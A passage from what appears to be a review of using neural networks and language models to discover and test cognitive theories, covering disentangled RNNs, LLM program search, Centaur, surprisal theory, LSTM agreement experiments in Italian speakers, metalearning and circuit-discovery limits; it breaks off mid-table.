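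Ji-An and colleagues added the new rule to an ordinary learning model. The model then predicted the monkeys' choices better than versions in which values decay towards zero, and nearly as well as the two-unit network. Anyone can now write down the rule and test it without the network. But the researchers ran no new experiments, so the evidence for the rule comes from the same monkeys whose data suggested it.

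Another finding came from data from separate, earlier experiments on rats and mice. In these tasks, each option usually led to one place and occasionally to another, and each place had its own chance of a reward. After a reward in the unusual place, an animal that simply repeats rewarded actions should choose the same option again, while one that understands the layout should switch to the option that usually leads there. Networks fitted to several of the animals did neither, and moved towards having no preference between the options. Animals that showed this pattern more strongly also tended to perform better.

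Small networks need about 500 to 3,000 choices from each individual before they beat ordinary models, but the people in the experiments had made only 150 to 200. The researchers therefore trained a large network on everyone's choices, then trained a small network for each person to match the large network's predictions for that person. The best small networks for people had 5 to 20 units, too many to plot completely, so the researchers summarised them with regressions. In a task with four options, for example, a reward for one option sometimes lowered the value of the others. Because each small network learns from a large one trained on everybody, some of what looks like one person's strategy may come from the group.

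### Charging the network for information

Miller, Eckstein and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Model Discovery via Disentangled RNNs*, let training decide how many quantities a network needs. Their network has five internal variables, each updated by a small network of its own. Every connection between them carries noise, and the network pays a price for reducing it:

total error = prediction error + β × information carried

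A connection that doesn't improve prediction enough to outweigh the penalty for using it fills with noise and carries no information. The researcher can then list the remaining variables and what each depends on, much as in a theory written by hand.

Miller and colleagues first tested this on two simulated learners. One kept a separate value for each of two options and updated only the value of the option it chose. The other tracked its average reward, whatever it chose, and used that average to adjust a preference between the options. In both cases, the network kept two of its five variables, and these depended on each other and on the choices and rewards in the same way as the learner's own variables. However, each learner made 500,000 choices, far more than most experiments provide.

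After being fitted to the choices of 20 rats, the network predicted their choices in sessions not used for training about as well as the best human-written model of the same data. The human-written model has a fast reward-seeking process, a slower tendency to repeat choices and a very slow process resembling the gambler's fallacy.

With a heavy penalty on information, the network fitted to one rat's choices had a single variable that mixed reward-seeking with repetition. A lighter penalty gave repetition its own variable, and a still lighter one added a third, very slow variable. This slow variable changed how the other two learned, whereas the slow process in the human-written model affects choices directly. An experiment could test this difference.

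The example also shows a problem with counting constructs this way. The number of variables depended on β, which the researcher sets, so no one can say how many processes a rat has without first deciding how much accuracy an extra process must add. Miller and colleagues recommend fitting several networks with different values of β. They describe the results as hypotheses, with no guarantee that the brain works the same way. *Disentangling Interpretable Cognitive Variables That Support Human Generalization* extends the method to a more complex task in which people have to discover hidden structure.

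### Searching for a program

Even with a tiny network, the researcher must still turn curves into a rule. Castro, Tomasev and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Symbolic Cognitive Models from Human and Animal Behavior*, avoided this step by searching for rules written as computer programs. A large language model proposes changes to a program that predicts choices. The search fits each new program's parameters to the data, scores its predictions, and returns the better programs to the language model for further changes. Adding the drift towards the other option's value, for instance, would change one line of a program.

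The programs predicted choices better than the best existing models for each of three species doing a reward-learning task. The search outputs the theory directly, so nobody has to interpret a network's hidden activity. But a program that grows by small additions can become hard to understand, and several later methods try to prevent this. *AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning* introduces DataDIVER, which rewards programs for being simple as well as accurate. *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (2026) adds checks that reject illogical programs and a periodic step that removes parameters that contribute nothing.

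*Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* (2026) applies a similar search to repeated games of rock-paper-scissors. The search started with a program that chose each option at random, the ideal strategy in theory, and changed it to fit how people and language models play. The resulting programs suggest that leading language models can play with more strategic depth than people. The paper also notes that a standard statistical penalty for extra parameters is a poor measure of interpretability, because a program with only two adjustable numbers might still contain many special cases that make it hard to follow.

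Mehta, Singh and colleagues used a more direct test of readability on programs that predict brain activity rather than choices. In *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models* (2026), one copy of a language model describes a program in at most 200 words, and a fresh copy tries to rebuild it from the description. One program's predictions of responses in the visual cortex had a correlation of 0.488 with recorded activity, compared with 0.451 for the rebuilt versions. The same test would suit programs that predict choices, since a theory that can't be rebuilt from a short summary is hard for psychologists to use.

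Program searches, unlike fitting a small network, are also biased toward familiar constructs, because the language model was trained on the psychological literature. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior* counts this training as an advantage because the model can draw on existing theories, and it does make the programs easier to connect with those theories. But the model may propose a construct simply because it is well known, so finding a familiar construct is weak evidence that the data required it.

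*Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) uses language models to explain mistakes on ARC puzzles, in which people infer a rule for transforming coloured grids from a few examples. Given a person's wrong answer, a language model edits a program that solves the puzzle correctly to make it produce that answer instead. For example, if the rule is to recolour the largest shape and the person recoloured every shape, the model might delete the step that selects the largest. The researchers collected 93,855 such programs for human answers to 723 puzzles. Different edits can often produce the same mistake, so an edit is a convincing account of a person's reasoning only if it also predicts that person's mistakes on other puzzles.

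Most of these methods have had little testing on new participants. DataDIVER's programs made some predictions that the researchers confirmed by re-analysing existing data. These confirmed predictions are better evidence than a good fit, because the search hadn't selected the programs for them.

### Centaur

Each network described so far was fitted to one task or a few similar ones. In 2025, Marcel Binz and colleagues introduced Centaur, which they made by training a language model with 70 billion weights on Psych-101, the collection of 160 experiments. Centaur predicted new participants' choices better than models psychologists had designed for the individual tasks, and it generalised to some tasks outside its training.

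Binz and colleagues used Centaur to improve a theory of how people choose between two products rated by several experts, some more reliable than others. Another language model had suggested that people choose the product with more favourable ratings and consult the most reliable expert only to break a tie. The researchers looked for choices that Centaur predicted well but this rule did not. In many of them, people had followed a more reliable expert even though the other product had more favourable ratings. A revised model that weighed both considerations together predicted choices about as well as Centaur.

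This is again scientific regret minimisation, but with one general network instead of a new one for each task. The revision is modest, since weighing evidence by its reliability is an old idea in decision research, but it has the advantage that psychologists can use it without Centaur.

Critics doubt that Centaur bases its predictions on the information people use. People often repeat or alternate their choices, so a model could do well by continuing the sequence and ignoring the task. Oh and Gobet report that Xie and Zhu found in 2025 that Centaur kept much of its accuracy when given little more than a participant's past choices, and that Liu and Ding found that removing the instructions did little harm to its performance. Each pair tested Centaur on only four experiments.

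Oh and Gobet repeated these tests on 27 experiments with eight of their own smaller models. They measured how much of a model's advantage over guessing remained after they removed information:

retention = (error from guessing − error after removal) / (error from guessing − original error)

If guessing gives an error of 0.69, the full prompt 0.49 and the reduced prompt 0.59, half the advantage remains. The average results were:

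| What the model received | Retention |
|---|---|
| Everything | 1.00 |
| Everything except the instructions | 0.84 |
| Past choices, with the content of stimuli and feedback hidden | −0.12 |
| Past choices and a minimal instruction only | −0.26 |

The models relied on what participants had seen and the feedback they had received. They also relied on trial order where it mattered. Shuffling earlier trials changed their predictions in a task where each question depended on the previous answer, but hardly affected them in a task with independent trials.

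These results contradict the claim that the models ignore the task, but they don't show that past choices are a poor basis for prediction. Negative retention means that the models did worse than guessing, probably because the reduced prompts were unlike anything in training. To find out how much past choices alone can predict, researchers would have to train a model on the reduced prompts. If that model did as well as the original, high accuracy on the full prompts would be no evidence that a model had learned anything about the task.

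A general model is also a less certain guide to the noise ceiling than its accuracy suggests. Oh and Gobet's models scored similarly on familiar experiments, which suggests a limit, but each doubling of the training data still improved the largest model slightly, and no such limit appeared in unfamiliar experiments. Oh and Gobet also mention GeCCo, in which a language model writes cognitive models as short programs. These programs matched or exceeded Centaur, and wherever one exceeded it, Centaur's accuracy can't be the ceiling.

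The ceiling may be higher still for individuals. Psych-101 doesn't link participants across experiments, so a model trained on it can't learn whether someone who takes risks with gambles also explores more when learning from rewards. Oh and Gobet propose collecting data from the same people across many tasks, which would show how much of the apparent noise in one experiment comes from stable differences between people.

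## Testing the network's solution in people

A rule found in a trained network is only a hypothesis about people or animals until someone tests it on new behaviour. Ji-An and colleagues' rule for unrewarded choices still needs such a test. In the earlier example, one unrewarded try raises the weaker option's value from 0.3 to 0.4 under the network's rule, but lowers it to 0.225 under the older theory.

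An experimenter can observe choices but not values, so the prediction needs a linking hypothesis, a stated rule that connects a quantity in the model to something measurable. One possibility is

probability of choosing an option = 1 / (1 + e^(5 × (other option's value − this option's value)))

If the other option has a value of 0.7, the animal starts with a 12% chance of choosing the weaker one. After the unrewarded try, the chance is 18% under the network's rule and 9% under the older theory. With enough such trials, an experimenter could tell which rule fits better. But animals may also tend to repeat their last choice. If the link from values to choices doesn't include this habit, habitual repetitions will be mistaken for support for the network's rule.

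### Four stages

Shah and colleagues divide the comparison of a model with people into four stages:

1. Adapt the task so that the model and the participants do equivalent versions of it.
2. State the linking hypothesis.
3. Compare the model's results with people's, especially in the conditions where theories disagree.
4. Repeat the comparison with other models, or with altered versions of the same one, to find out which features the match depends on.

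Their running example is work by Taylor Webb and others on Raven's Progressive Matrices, a reasoning test in which people work out the pattern in a grid of shapes and choose the missing piece. To give the test to a language model, Webb's group replaced each shape with digits for its type, size and colour. The digits keep the pattern but remove the need to pick out features from a picture. It may be fair to compare accuracy on the two versions, but a person's response time on the original includes time spent looking at the shapes.

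The third stage can mislead if researchers only calculate an overall fit. Suppose an experiment has twenty conditions, and two theories make different predictions in only two of them. A model that matches people in only the other eighteen has a 90% success rate but fails in the two conditions that distinguish the theories.

Shah and colleagues describe four common linking hypotheses:

| Link | Quantity in the model | Measure in people | Main weakness |
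|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity | Distance between the vectors for two items | Ratings or response times | The result depends on the layer and the measure of distance |
| Surprisal | How improbable a word is in its context | Reading time | Different models give different values |
| Prompting | The answer to the instructions participants received | Participants' answers | Small changes in wording can change the answer |
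| Process trace | Length of the text a model writes while reasoning | Response time or effort | The written steps may not be what produced the answer |

They recommend trying more than one link, since a match found with one may disappear with another. Their framework adapts an existing human experiment for a model. A researcher who has found a mechanism inside a network usually has to do the reverse and design an experiment for people around a weakness that the mechanism implies.

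### Is surprisal a theory?

Surprisal is the most widely used link in research on reading. A word's surprisal is −ln(P), where P is its probability given the words before it. A word with a probability of 50% has a surprisal of 0.7, and one with a probability of 1% has a surprisal of 4.6. Surprisal theory, which John Hale proposed in 2001 and Roger Levy developed in 2008, holds that

processing difficulty = a × surprisal + b

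where a is a positive constant and b is a baseline that can vary with the context. Researchers usually measure difficulty by reading time and take the probabilities from a language model.

Cotterell (2026), in *Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)*, argues that this claim is empty unless researchers have an independent reason for choosing a particular language model. Given any pattern of difficulty, it is possible to construct a language model that fits it:

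P(word) = e^(−difficulty of word) / sum of e^(−difficulty) over all possible words

Suppose only three words can follow "The cook stirred the", and their difficulties are 1 for "soup", 2 for "paint" and 3 for "sky". The formula gives them probabilities of 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%. Their surprisals are 0.41, 1.41 and 2.41, each 0.59 less than the word's difficulty, so the theory fits perfectly. If readers had found "sky" easiest and "soup" hardest, the formula would have made "sky" the most probable word, and the theory would have fitted just as well.

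Cotterell compares this with "survival of the fittest", which is true by definition if "fit" only means "reproduces a lot". Biologists solved that problem by treating fitness as a tendency that depends on an organism's body and environment, both of which they can study without counting its offspring. Surprisal theory long avoided a similar problem because researchers assumed that the right language model was the one that best described ordinary text. This assumption led to a falsifiable prediction that surprisal would predict reading times better as language models improved.

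The prediction held at first, but in 2023 Byung-Doh Oh and William Schuler found that, beyond a certain size, larger models predict reading times worse. Later studies found the same in four model families and in models whose training text excluded the passages people read. Tatsuki Kuribayashi and others replied that the middle layers of large models still match reading times well. Cotterell answers that this doesn't support the assumption, which was about how closely a model's final predictions match the text. The proposed remedy is to derive the language model from something else known about readers, such as the limits of their memory.

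In *Surprisal is Not a Theory*, Buxó-Lugo, De Santo and colleagues (2026) object to another habit, treating surprisal from different language models as interchangeable. They compared the predictions of three models of similar size with people's guesses about missing words in 3,085 sentences, most of which were missing their final word. The highest correlation between a model's probabilities and people's guesses was 0.45, and agreement was weaker for words that few people guessed. The models also reached their predictions differently. In GPT-2 and RoBERTa, the probabilities of people's answers changed sharply at the last layer, while in Pythia they changed gradually across layers.

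These differences matter for explaining how readers form predictions, but they are weaker evidence that the choice of model affects the final probabilities, which had a correlation of 0.92 between GPT-2 and Pythia. Cotterell also thinks the argument is too broad, because any way of measuring a theory at Marr's computational level involves some choice of algorithm. Still, both sides want researchers to justify their choice of model by something other than its fit to reading times.

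A mechanism found inside a network can provide this kind of justification, as long as the researcher works out, before testing people, which sentences it should handle poorly. Yair Lakretz and others did this in a series of studies of grammatical agreement.

### How a network remembers singular and plural

In "The boy near the cars greets the guy", the verb has to agree with "boy", although "cars" is closer. Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019), in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, studied how a recurrent network handles this. The network had learned only to predict the next word of English Wikipedia text. An LSTM (long short-term memory) network has units with gates, which control what each unit stores:

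new memory = f × old memory + i × new information

Here f is the forget gate and i is the input gate, both ranging from 0 to 1. Suppose a unit stores −1 for a singular subject. At "boy", f is 0 and i is 1, so the memory becomes −1. At "cars", f is 1 and i is 0, so the memory stays at −1 until the verb. If both gates were 0.5 when "cars" supplied +1, the memory would become 0.5 × (−1) + 0.5 × 1 = 0, and the network would lose the subject's number.

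Lakretz and colleagues switched off each of the network's 1,300 units in turn. Only two units consistently affected accuracy on sentences with another noun between the subject and the verb. Without the unit for singular subjects, accuracy on sentences like "The boy near the cars greets" fell from 87% to 54%, where guessing gives 50%. Without the unit for plural subjects, accuracy on sentences like "The boys near the car greet" fell from 92% to 48%. The activity of a third unit tracked the phrase that separates subject and verb, and this unit had strong connections to the two number units. The network therefore seems to use some information about syntax to control how long it stores the subject's number.

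Switching off either number unit did little harm when the subject and verb were next to each other. Other units also carried number, but they changed to match each new noun, so they helped only when no other noun came between the subject and its verb.

### Sentences that should overload the mechanism

With so few units for storing number over a distance, the network should have trouble remembering two numbers at once. Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues (2020), in *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans*, give this example:

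"The boy that the farmer near the fathers watches knows the daughters."

The outer verb, "knows", agrees with "boy", and the inner verb, "watches", agrees with "farmer". When the network reaches "farmer", its number units are already storing the number of "boy". The other units can store the number of "farmer", but only until the number of "fathers" replaces it. The network should therefore get the outer verb right and the inner verb wrong, at least when "boy" and "farmer" differ in number.

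This prediction is useful because the outer subject and verb are always further apart than the inner ones, so the outer verb would be harder if distance alone made agreement difficult. Psychologists had already rejected that simple theory, but some of its successors also have trouble explaining errors on the inner verb. In one, errors happen when another noun's grammatical number spreads up the syntactic tree and interferes with the subject's. In the nested sentence, the interfering noun, "boy", is higher in the tree than the inner subject, "farmer", so its number would have to spread down.

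A third theory is consistent with the network. According to Richard Lewis and Shravan Vasishth's retrieval theory, a reader who reaches a verb searches memory for a matching subject and sometimes finds the wrong one. Simulations of this theory give longer processing times at the inner verb than at the outer one. Lakretz and colleagues say the theory should therefore also predict more errors at the inner verb, although nobody had calculated how many.

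For the experiment, the researchers switched to Italian, partly because English plural verbs look the same as infinitives, which makes those forms much more common. To check first that the mechanism was not peculiar to one network, they used an existing Italian network and trained 19 more with different random seeds. In 19 of the 20, the most important unit stored grammatical number over a distance in much the same way as in the English network. Switching off two units reduced average accuracy to chance for plural subjects followed by a singular noun. Switching off more reduced it below chance, because the networks treated the singular as a default.

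They then compared four kinds of sentence. In the nested ones, the outer verb comes after the inner clause. In the successive ones, the network has finished with the first subject before it meets the second. These are the researchers' translations of the sentence beginnings, along with the prediction for the inner verb when the two subjects differ in number:

| Sentence type | Example | Prediction for the inner verb |
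|---|---|---|
| Short successive | The son says that the boy loves | Good |
| Long successive | The son says that the friend next to the boy knows | Good |
| Short nested | The son that the boy observes avoids | None, since the other units may help |
| Long nested | The son that the girl next to the fathers loves avoids | Poor |

The original Italian network made almost no errors on successive sentences. On the inner verb of nested sentences, it made many errors but did better than chance when the sentences were short, and did worse than chance when they were long, usually giving the inner verb the number of the outer subject. It did better than chance on the outer verb throughout. The network failed where it was expected to, as predicted from its mechanism.

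### Testing the prediction on people

The participants were 61 psychology students at the University of Milano-Bicocca, all native Italian speakers. Each judged 540 sentences over two sessions. A third of the sentences were acceptable, a third had a verb with the wrong number, and a third were fillers, many of them with other kinds of mistake. In one translated example, "the brother that the student welcome loves the farmers", the inner verb "welcome" is plural when it should be singular.

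The words appeared one at a time, every half second. Participants pressed a key as soon as they noticed a mistake, and after the sentence they chose "correct" or "incorrect". They then learned whether they had answered correctly. Each session began with 40 practice sentences.

The network made an error when, before seeing the verb, it gave the wrong form a higher probability than the right one. Participants made an error when they failed to notice a wrong verb on the screen. The hypothesis linking these two kinds of error is that people are more likely to miss a wrong verb in sentences where the network predicts it. This seems reasonable if readers predict whether the coming verb will be singular or plural and check the verb against their prediction. In the retrieval theory, however, the mistake happens after the verb appears.

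People also miss mistakes when their attention lapses, so their overall error rate can't be compared directly with the network's. Lakretz and colleagues instead predicted how people's error rates would differ between conditions. When a sentence's two subjects differ in number, people should make more errors on the inner verb of a long nested sentence than on its outer verb, and more than on the inner verb of a short nested sentence.

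The results for the inner verb, for sentences whose subjects differ in number, were:

| Sentence type | Network | People |
|---|---|---|
| Successive, short or long | Almost no errors | Relatively few errors |
| Short nested | Many errors, but better than chance | More affected by the difference in number than on the outer verb |
| Long nested | Worse than chance | More affected than on the outer verb, but slightly better than chance |

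The first prediction was correct. A difference in number between the two subjects increased people's errors more on the inner verb than on the outer one, in both long nested sentences (p = 0.008) and short ones (p = 0.02). This supports a theory in which the first subject occupies a limited memory for number until its verb arrives. It counts against theories based on distance, but it can't distinguish the network's mechanism from the retrieval theory.

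The second prediction failed. People made more errors in long nested sentences than in short ones, but the effect of a difference in number did not increase significantly. The network shows this increase because it divides the task between the number units and the units that store only the latest noun. The experiment therefore does not support the idea that people divide the task this way, though a larger experiment might detect a smaller increase.

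People also didn't share the network's failure on the inner verb, and were still slightly better than chance on long nested sentences (p = 0.028). If people could store only one grammatical number and applied it to both verbs, they would usually fail to detect an incorrect inner verb, as the network did. A theory that limits people to one stored number is therefore too strict. Lakretz and colleagues suggest that people may be able to store two numbers but not three, in which case they would differ from the network only in degree. Alternatively, people may have a recursive procedure that can handle as many levels of nesting as memory allows.

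Testing sentences with a third level would be difficult because people find them nearly impossible to understand. Both explanations predict this trouble with understanding, so the type of error people make might be more informative than how many they make. Someone whose memory is full should make the third verb agree with an earlier subject, and so do worse than chance when that subject differs in number from the correct one, whereas someone who has lost track should guess.

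The sizes of these effects may also not apply to other sentences. The main analysis used only sentences in which the interfering noun was plural, because earlier work had found that people make more errors with plural nouns, which makes differences easier to detect.

### Transformers and a different explanation

LSTM networks were already out of date when the Italian study appeared, so in *Can Transformers Process Recursive Nested Constructions, Like Humans?*, Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues (2022) tested eight transformers, including four sizes of GPT-2 and two of RoBERTa. Attention gives a transformer direct access to earlier words, so it doesn't have to carry a subject's number forward in a gated unit.

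The English models made almost no errors on the inner verb in sentences like "The keys that the man holds are". When the researchers added a three-word phrase, as in "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are", accuracy on that verb fell below chance for some combinations of singular and plural. All the English models still did better than chance on the outer verb. The two Italian transformers did poorly even on short nested sentences, probably because they had too little training, so they add little to the comparison with Italian speakers.

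The English results complicate the argument from errors to mechanisms. The researchers had attributed the LSTM's failure to its having few storage units, but transformers, which don't have those units, failed on the same verb. Nobody had found out how the transformers tracked grammatical number, so their failure may have had a different cause.

One possible cause is a bias toward plural verbs. The GPT-2 models did worse than chance only when the inner subject was singular and the nouns on both sides were plural, as in "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds". They also made more errors on singular subjects in general. This bias, together with interference from "cabinets", could produce the failure even in a model with room to store both numbers. But the two RoBERTa models also failed when the inner subject was plural and the other nouns were singular, so this explanation doesn't fit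 them.

### Did people and models take the same test?

Andrew Lampinen argued in 2023 that these comparisons were unfair, because only the human participants had received instructions, practice and feedback. Millière (2024) reports in *Language Models as Models of Language* that Lampinen gave the transformer Chinchilla several example sentences before each test sentence. Chinchilla then did better than people even in the hardest conditions. Without examples, the large model GPT-3 had done no better than chance on the difficult nested sentences.

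Lampinen also re-analysed the human data and found that people seemed to be near chance the first few times they met the difficult structures, even after the practice session. This changes the comparison for the inner verb of long nested sentences:

| Who or what did the test | Preparation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Italian LSTM | None | Worse than chance |
| GPT-2 models | None | Worse than chance for one combination of numbers |
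| Chinchilla | Several examples | Better than people |
| People, first few attempts | Instructions and practice | Near chance |
| People, whole experiment | Instructions, practice and feedback | Slightly better than chance |

The original conclusion that people can do something these networks can't is therefore unreliable for transformers. It may still be right for the LSTM, since nobody has tested one after similar practice. If the LSTM fails because it has too few storage units, reading several examples first shouldn't help much, because that doesn't add units. An improvement would count against this explanation.

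Practice may also have taught people and Chinchilla a shortcut instead of how to handle nested clauses. In all four sentence types in the Italian experiment, the inner verb agrees with the second noun. A participant who noticed this could check that verb against that noun and ignore the structure of the sentence. The examples given to Chinchilla could have revealed a similar shortcut. To rule this out, experimenters could train people and models on these sentences and then test both on new ones in which the inner subject is the third noun.

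Millière compares the problem to one in research on infants and animals, who may understand a task but fail it because of poor memory or motor control. Success can also mislead, since a model can pass a test of syntax by using shortcuts. Even when people and models get the same preparation, the type of response can affect the results. Models often do worse when asked whether a sentence is grammatical than the probabilities they give to grammatical and ungrammatical sentences would suggest. In the Italian experiment, people gave judgements but the network was tested on its probabilities, which may be the easier test.

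### Learning to recombine

In research on compositionality, a network's solution has also led to predictions about human learning. In a typical test, a network learns commands such as "jump twice", which means JUMP JUMP, and then must carry out new combinations. Early deep networks often did well on the training commands but badly on the new ones. Russin and colleagues discuss two remedies: building a bias towards composition into the architecture, and metalearning, or learning to learn.

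In metalearning, the network trains on many small tasks instead of one. In an invented example, "zup" means CLAP in one task and "kel" means to do the action twice, so "zup kel" means CLAP CLAP. In the next task, "zup" means STAMP and "kel" means to do the action three times. Because the meanings keep changing, the network can't succeed by storing them in its weights. It has to work out each word's meaning in the current task from a few examples, then combine the meanings.

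Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni used this method in 2023 to train the network mentioned earlier, which matched people's accuracy and errors in recombining familiar elements. Both the network and people responded to made-up instructions with a sequence of symbols, so the researchers could compare their responses directly. The result counts against the claim that a network must have built-in rules to recombine words as people do. The match in errors is weaker evidence because Lake and Baroni included human-like mistakes in the training, which made the network partly a behaviour-fitted one.

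Metalearned networks have two ways of learning. In-weight learning changes the network's connection weights through training, while in-context learning leaves them fixed and uses the examples in the current input. Russin and colleagues suggest that pretraining a language model is a kind of metalearning, which would explain why such models can learn a new task from a few examples.

In-context learning and learning by changing weights should respond differently to the order of examples. When a network learns by changing its weights, training on a block of one kind of example and then a block of another tends to overwrite what it learned from the first. Mixing the examples prevents this. In-context learning doesn't overwrite anything in the weights, and grouping related examples can make a rule easier to spot. In 2022, Ronald Dekker and others found that people recombined what they had learned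 more successfully when related training examples came close together, a pattern that resembles in-context learning.

Jacob Russin, Ellie Pavlick and Michael J. Frank used this difference to question an older theory that people have one system for learning rules quickly and another for learning gradually by trial and error. They found that a single metalearned network could show both effects of order, benefiting from grouped examples when in-context learning worked and from mixed examples when it had to rely on changes to its weights. The two human learning systems might therefore be two ways of using one network.

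Dekker's results came before this explanation, so they don't test it. A new experiment could keep the rule the same but make the examples harder to remember, for instance by adding long delays between them. If people then fall back on gradual learning, they should learn better when the examples are mixed than when they are grouped. The experimenters would have to decide in advance how long a delay should cause the switch, because otherwise they could explain any result by saying that people had used the other way of learning.

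## Judging what the result shows about the mind

When people behave as a network's solution predicts, the conclusion that they solve the task in the same way depends on three claims: the researchers have described the network correctly, its solution isn't peculiar to that network, and people share it. If each claim is 80% likely given the ones before it, the chance that all three are true is about 51%.

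### Several descriptions of one network

Suppose a tiny network has to say whether exactly one of two switches is on. It has four hidden units, each of which is 1 when its condition holds and 0 otherwise:

| Switches on | Unit 1: at least one | Unit 2: both | Unit 3: only the first | Unit 4: only the second | Unit 1 − unit 2 + unit 3 + unit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
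| First | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Second | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The network outputs "yes" when the total in the last column is above 0.5. Units 1 and 2 alone get every answer right, and so do units 3 and 4. A researcher who keeps only the first pair might say that the network checks for "at least one, but not both", while one who keeps only the second might say that it checks for two separate cases. Each has found a circuit, meaning a part of the network that can do the task alone, but has accurately described only half the network.

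Méloux and colleagues showed in 2025 that this problem is common in networks small enough for the researchers to test every candidate explanation. On toy tasks, several circuits reproduced the same behaviour, and a single circuit could have several interpretations. More than one way of matching an algorithm to a network also passed the usual causal tests.

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, looked for alternative circuits in three pretrained language models. The models were given questions that took two steps, for instance from the Eiffel Tower to France and from France to its capital. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and replaced their activity with activity from a question about the first step only. In 28 of 32 cases, the model then favoured the intermediate answer, such as "France" over "Paris". Replacing the activity of 12 random neurons never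 had this effect. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the answer.

The neurons' effects mostly added up, so these subsets needn't be rival mechanisms. If 12 neurons each push the answer by one point and it takes four points to change it, any four of them are enough. In that case, "these neurons add up evidence" would be a better description than a list of four particular neurons. This would also explain why alternative subsets were more common when the model's confidence was low (13 of 15 cases) than when it was high (4 of 13), though Yavuz chose the dividing line after seeing some of the results.

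Yavuz also found a case in which relying on ablation alone would have been misleading. In a smaller model that answered questions about capital cities, setting 12 chosen neurons to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while doing the same to random neurons made almost no difference. But the 12 neurons' activity was nearly the same for every question, so replacing it with their activity from questions about other capitals had almost no effect. The ablation result therefore doesn't show that these neurons store the capital.

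Researchers can also make the opposite mistake and treat every difference between circuits as a difference in mechanism. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) automatically extracted 75 circuits from five language models on one task, which was to continue a sequence of tokens that had appeared earlier in the text. The circuits for rare tokens were larger than those for common tokens and had different connections. A researcher who compared only the connections might have reported separate mechanisms for rare and common tokens.

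However, connections from one group's circuits also helped with the other groups' tokens. In every model but the smallest, the connections that most groups shared were enough to achieve at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The same method did detect a difference in small networks that used different components for two rules. The study didn't test for specialisation at particular positions in the text or within a component.

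By contrast, *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports that its alternative circuits were not functionally interchangeable. Researchers therefore have to test whether circuits are interchangeable by trying each one on the inputs that produced the others.

When several descriptions pass the same tests, a theory of the task can help researchers choose between them. Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024), in *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, give an example from speech research. Neuroscientists had long known where the relevant brain circuits were, but they understood the parts' functions better only after theorists proposed the steps that speech processing requires. Vilas and colleagues also warn that researchers who claim to start without a theory still choose which components to examine and what to count as a response.

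### What a search can establish

Yavuz could test every subset of 12 neurons because there are only 4,096. Each extra neuron doubles the number of subsets, so 100 neurons have more than 10³⁰, too many to test one by one. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) asked whether any shortcut exists.

They studied several versions of the problem mathematically. In one, the researcher looks for a circuit within a given size limit that gives the same answer as the whole network on one input. This problem is NP-complete, which means that, on the standard assumption that P and NP are different, no method can solve every case in a reasonable time as networks grow. Finding a circuit that works for all possible inputs is harder still. The problem remains hard when the network is shallow, and when the researcher will accept a circuit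 that is only close to the smallest. Counting the circuits is also intractable, so a researcher who has found one generally can't calculate how many others there are.

An easier goal is to find a circuit that works and contains at least one neuron it needs. A researcher can find such a circuit by removing neurons until the answer changes, then putting the last one back. But the other neurons in the circuit may be unnecessary, so the circuit shows less about how the network works. Adolfi and colleagues think popular methods often find circuits like this, which would explain why the results sometimes fail on new inputs.

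These are worst-case results, and trained networks might be easier to analyse, but Adolfi and colleagues think the experimental evidence so far is against this. In *Resource demands of an implementationist approach to cognition*, Adolfi and van Rooij (2023) had earlier argued that understanding circuits would still be computationally hard after researchers had removed many other obstacles. Their argument is relevant to whether cognitive scientists should start from circuits.

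A researcher can establish something useful about a circuit without finding the smallest one. In *The price of knowing how a network computes*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) distinguish the claim that a small set of components is enough from the claim that no smaller set is. Finding one set that works proves the first claim, but proving the second requires ruling out every smaller set. In seven language models, they confirmed 220 of 223 claims that a set of attention heads of a given size was enough. Ruling out every head on its own took about 1,000 interventions per model, and ruling out every pair took between 100,000 and 300,000.

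A claim that a network lacks a construct needs much more evidence than a claim that it has one. A researcher can show that the construct is present by finding a variable that represents it, but to show that it is absent, the researcher has to exclude every place and form in which such a variable could exist.

Small samples can also make circuits seem to work when they don't. He and colleagues required a set of heads to determine the answer on a fixed share of prompts, then examined cases in which every candidate set fell half a percentage point short of that share. 38% of the time, an ordinary estimate from 100 prompts still found a set that seemed to pass. With 2,000 prompts, the rate was 16%.

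### Two ways to add on a clock

A correct description of one network may not apply to another. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained many small networks on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. On a 12-hour clock, three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock, so 10 + 3 = 1. Their networks used 59 numbers instead of 12.

Earlier work had found that a trained network places the numbers around a circle, each at its own angle. In what Zhong and colleagues call the Clock algorithm, the network adds the two angles and reads off the number at the result. They found another solution, the Pizza algorithm, in which the network takes the point halfway between the two numbers. If w is the angle between neighbouring numbers, the halfway point for a and b is

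cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

The part in the second pair of brackets depends only on the sum a + b. The halfway points of all pairs with the same sum on the clock therefore lie on one line through the centre, and the network can find the answer by working out which line, or thin slice around it, contains the point. The first factor depends on how far apart the two numbers are, and its absolute value is the point's distance from the centre.

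The algorithms therefore differ in how strongly they support an answer c:

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

On a 12-hour clock, w is 30 degrees, and the support for the right answer is:

| Sum | Steps between the numbers | Clock | Pizza |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 + 7 = 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
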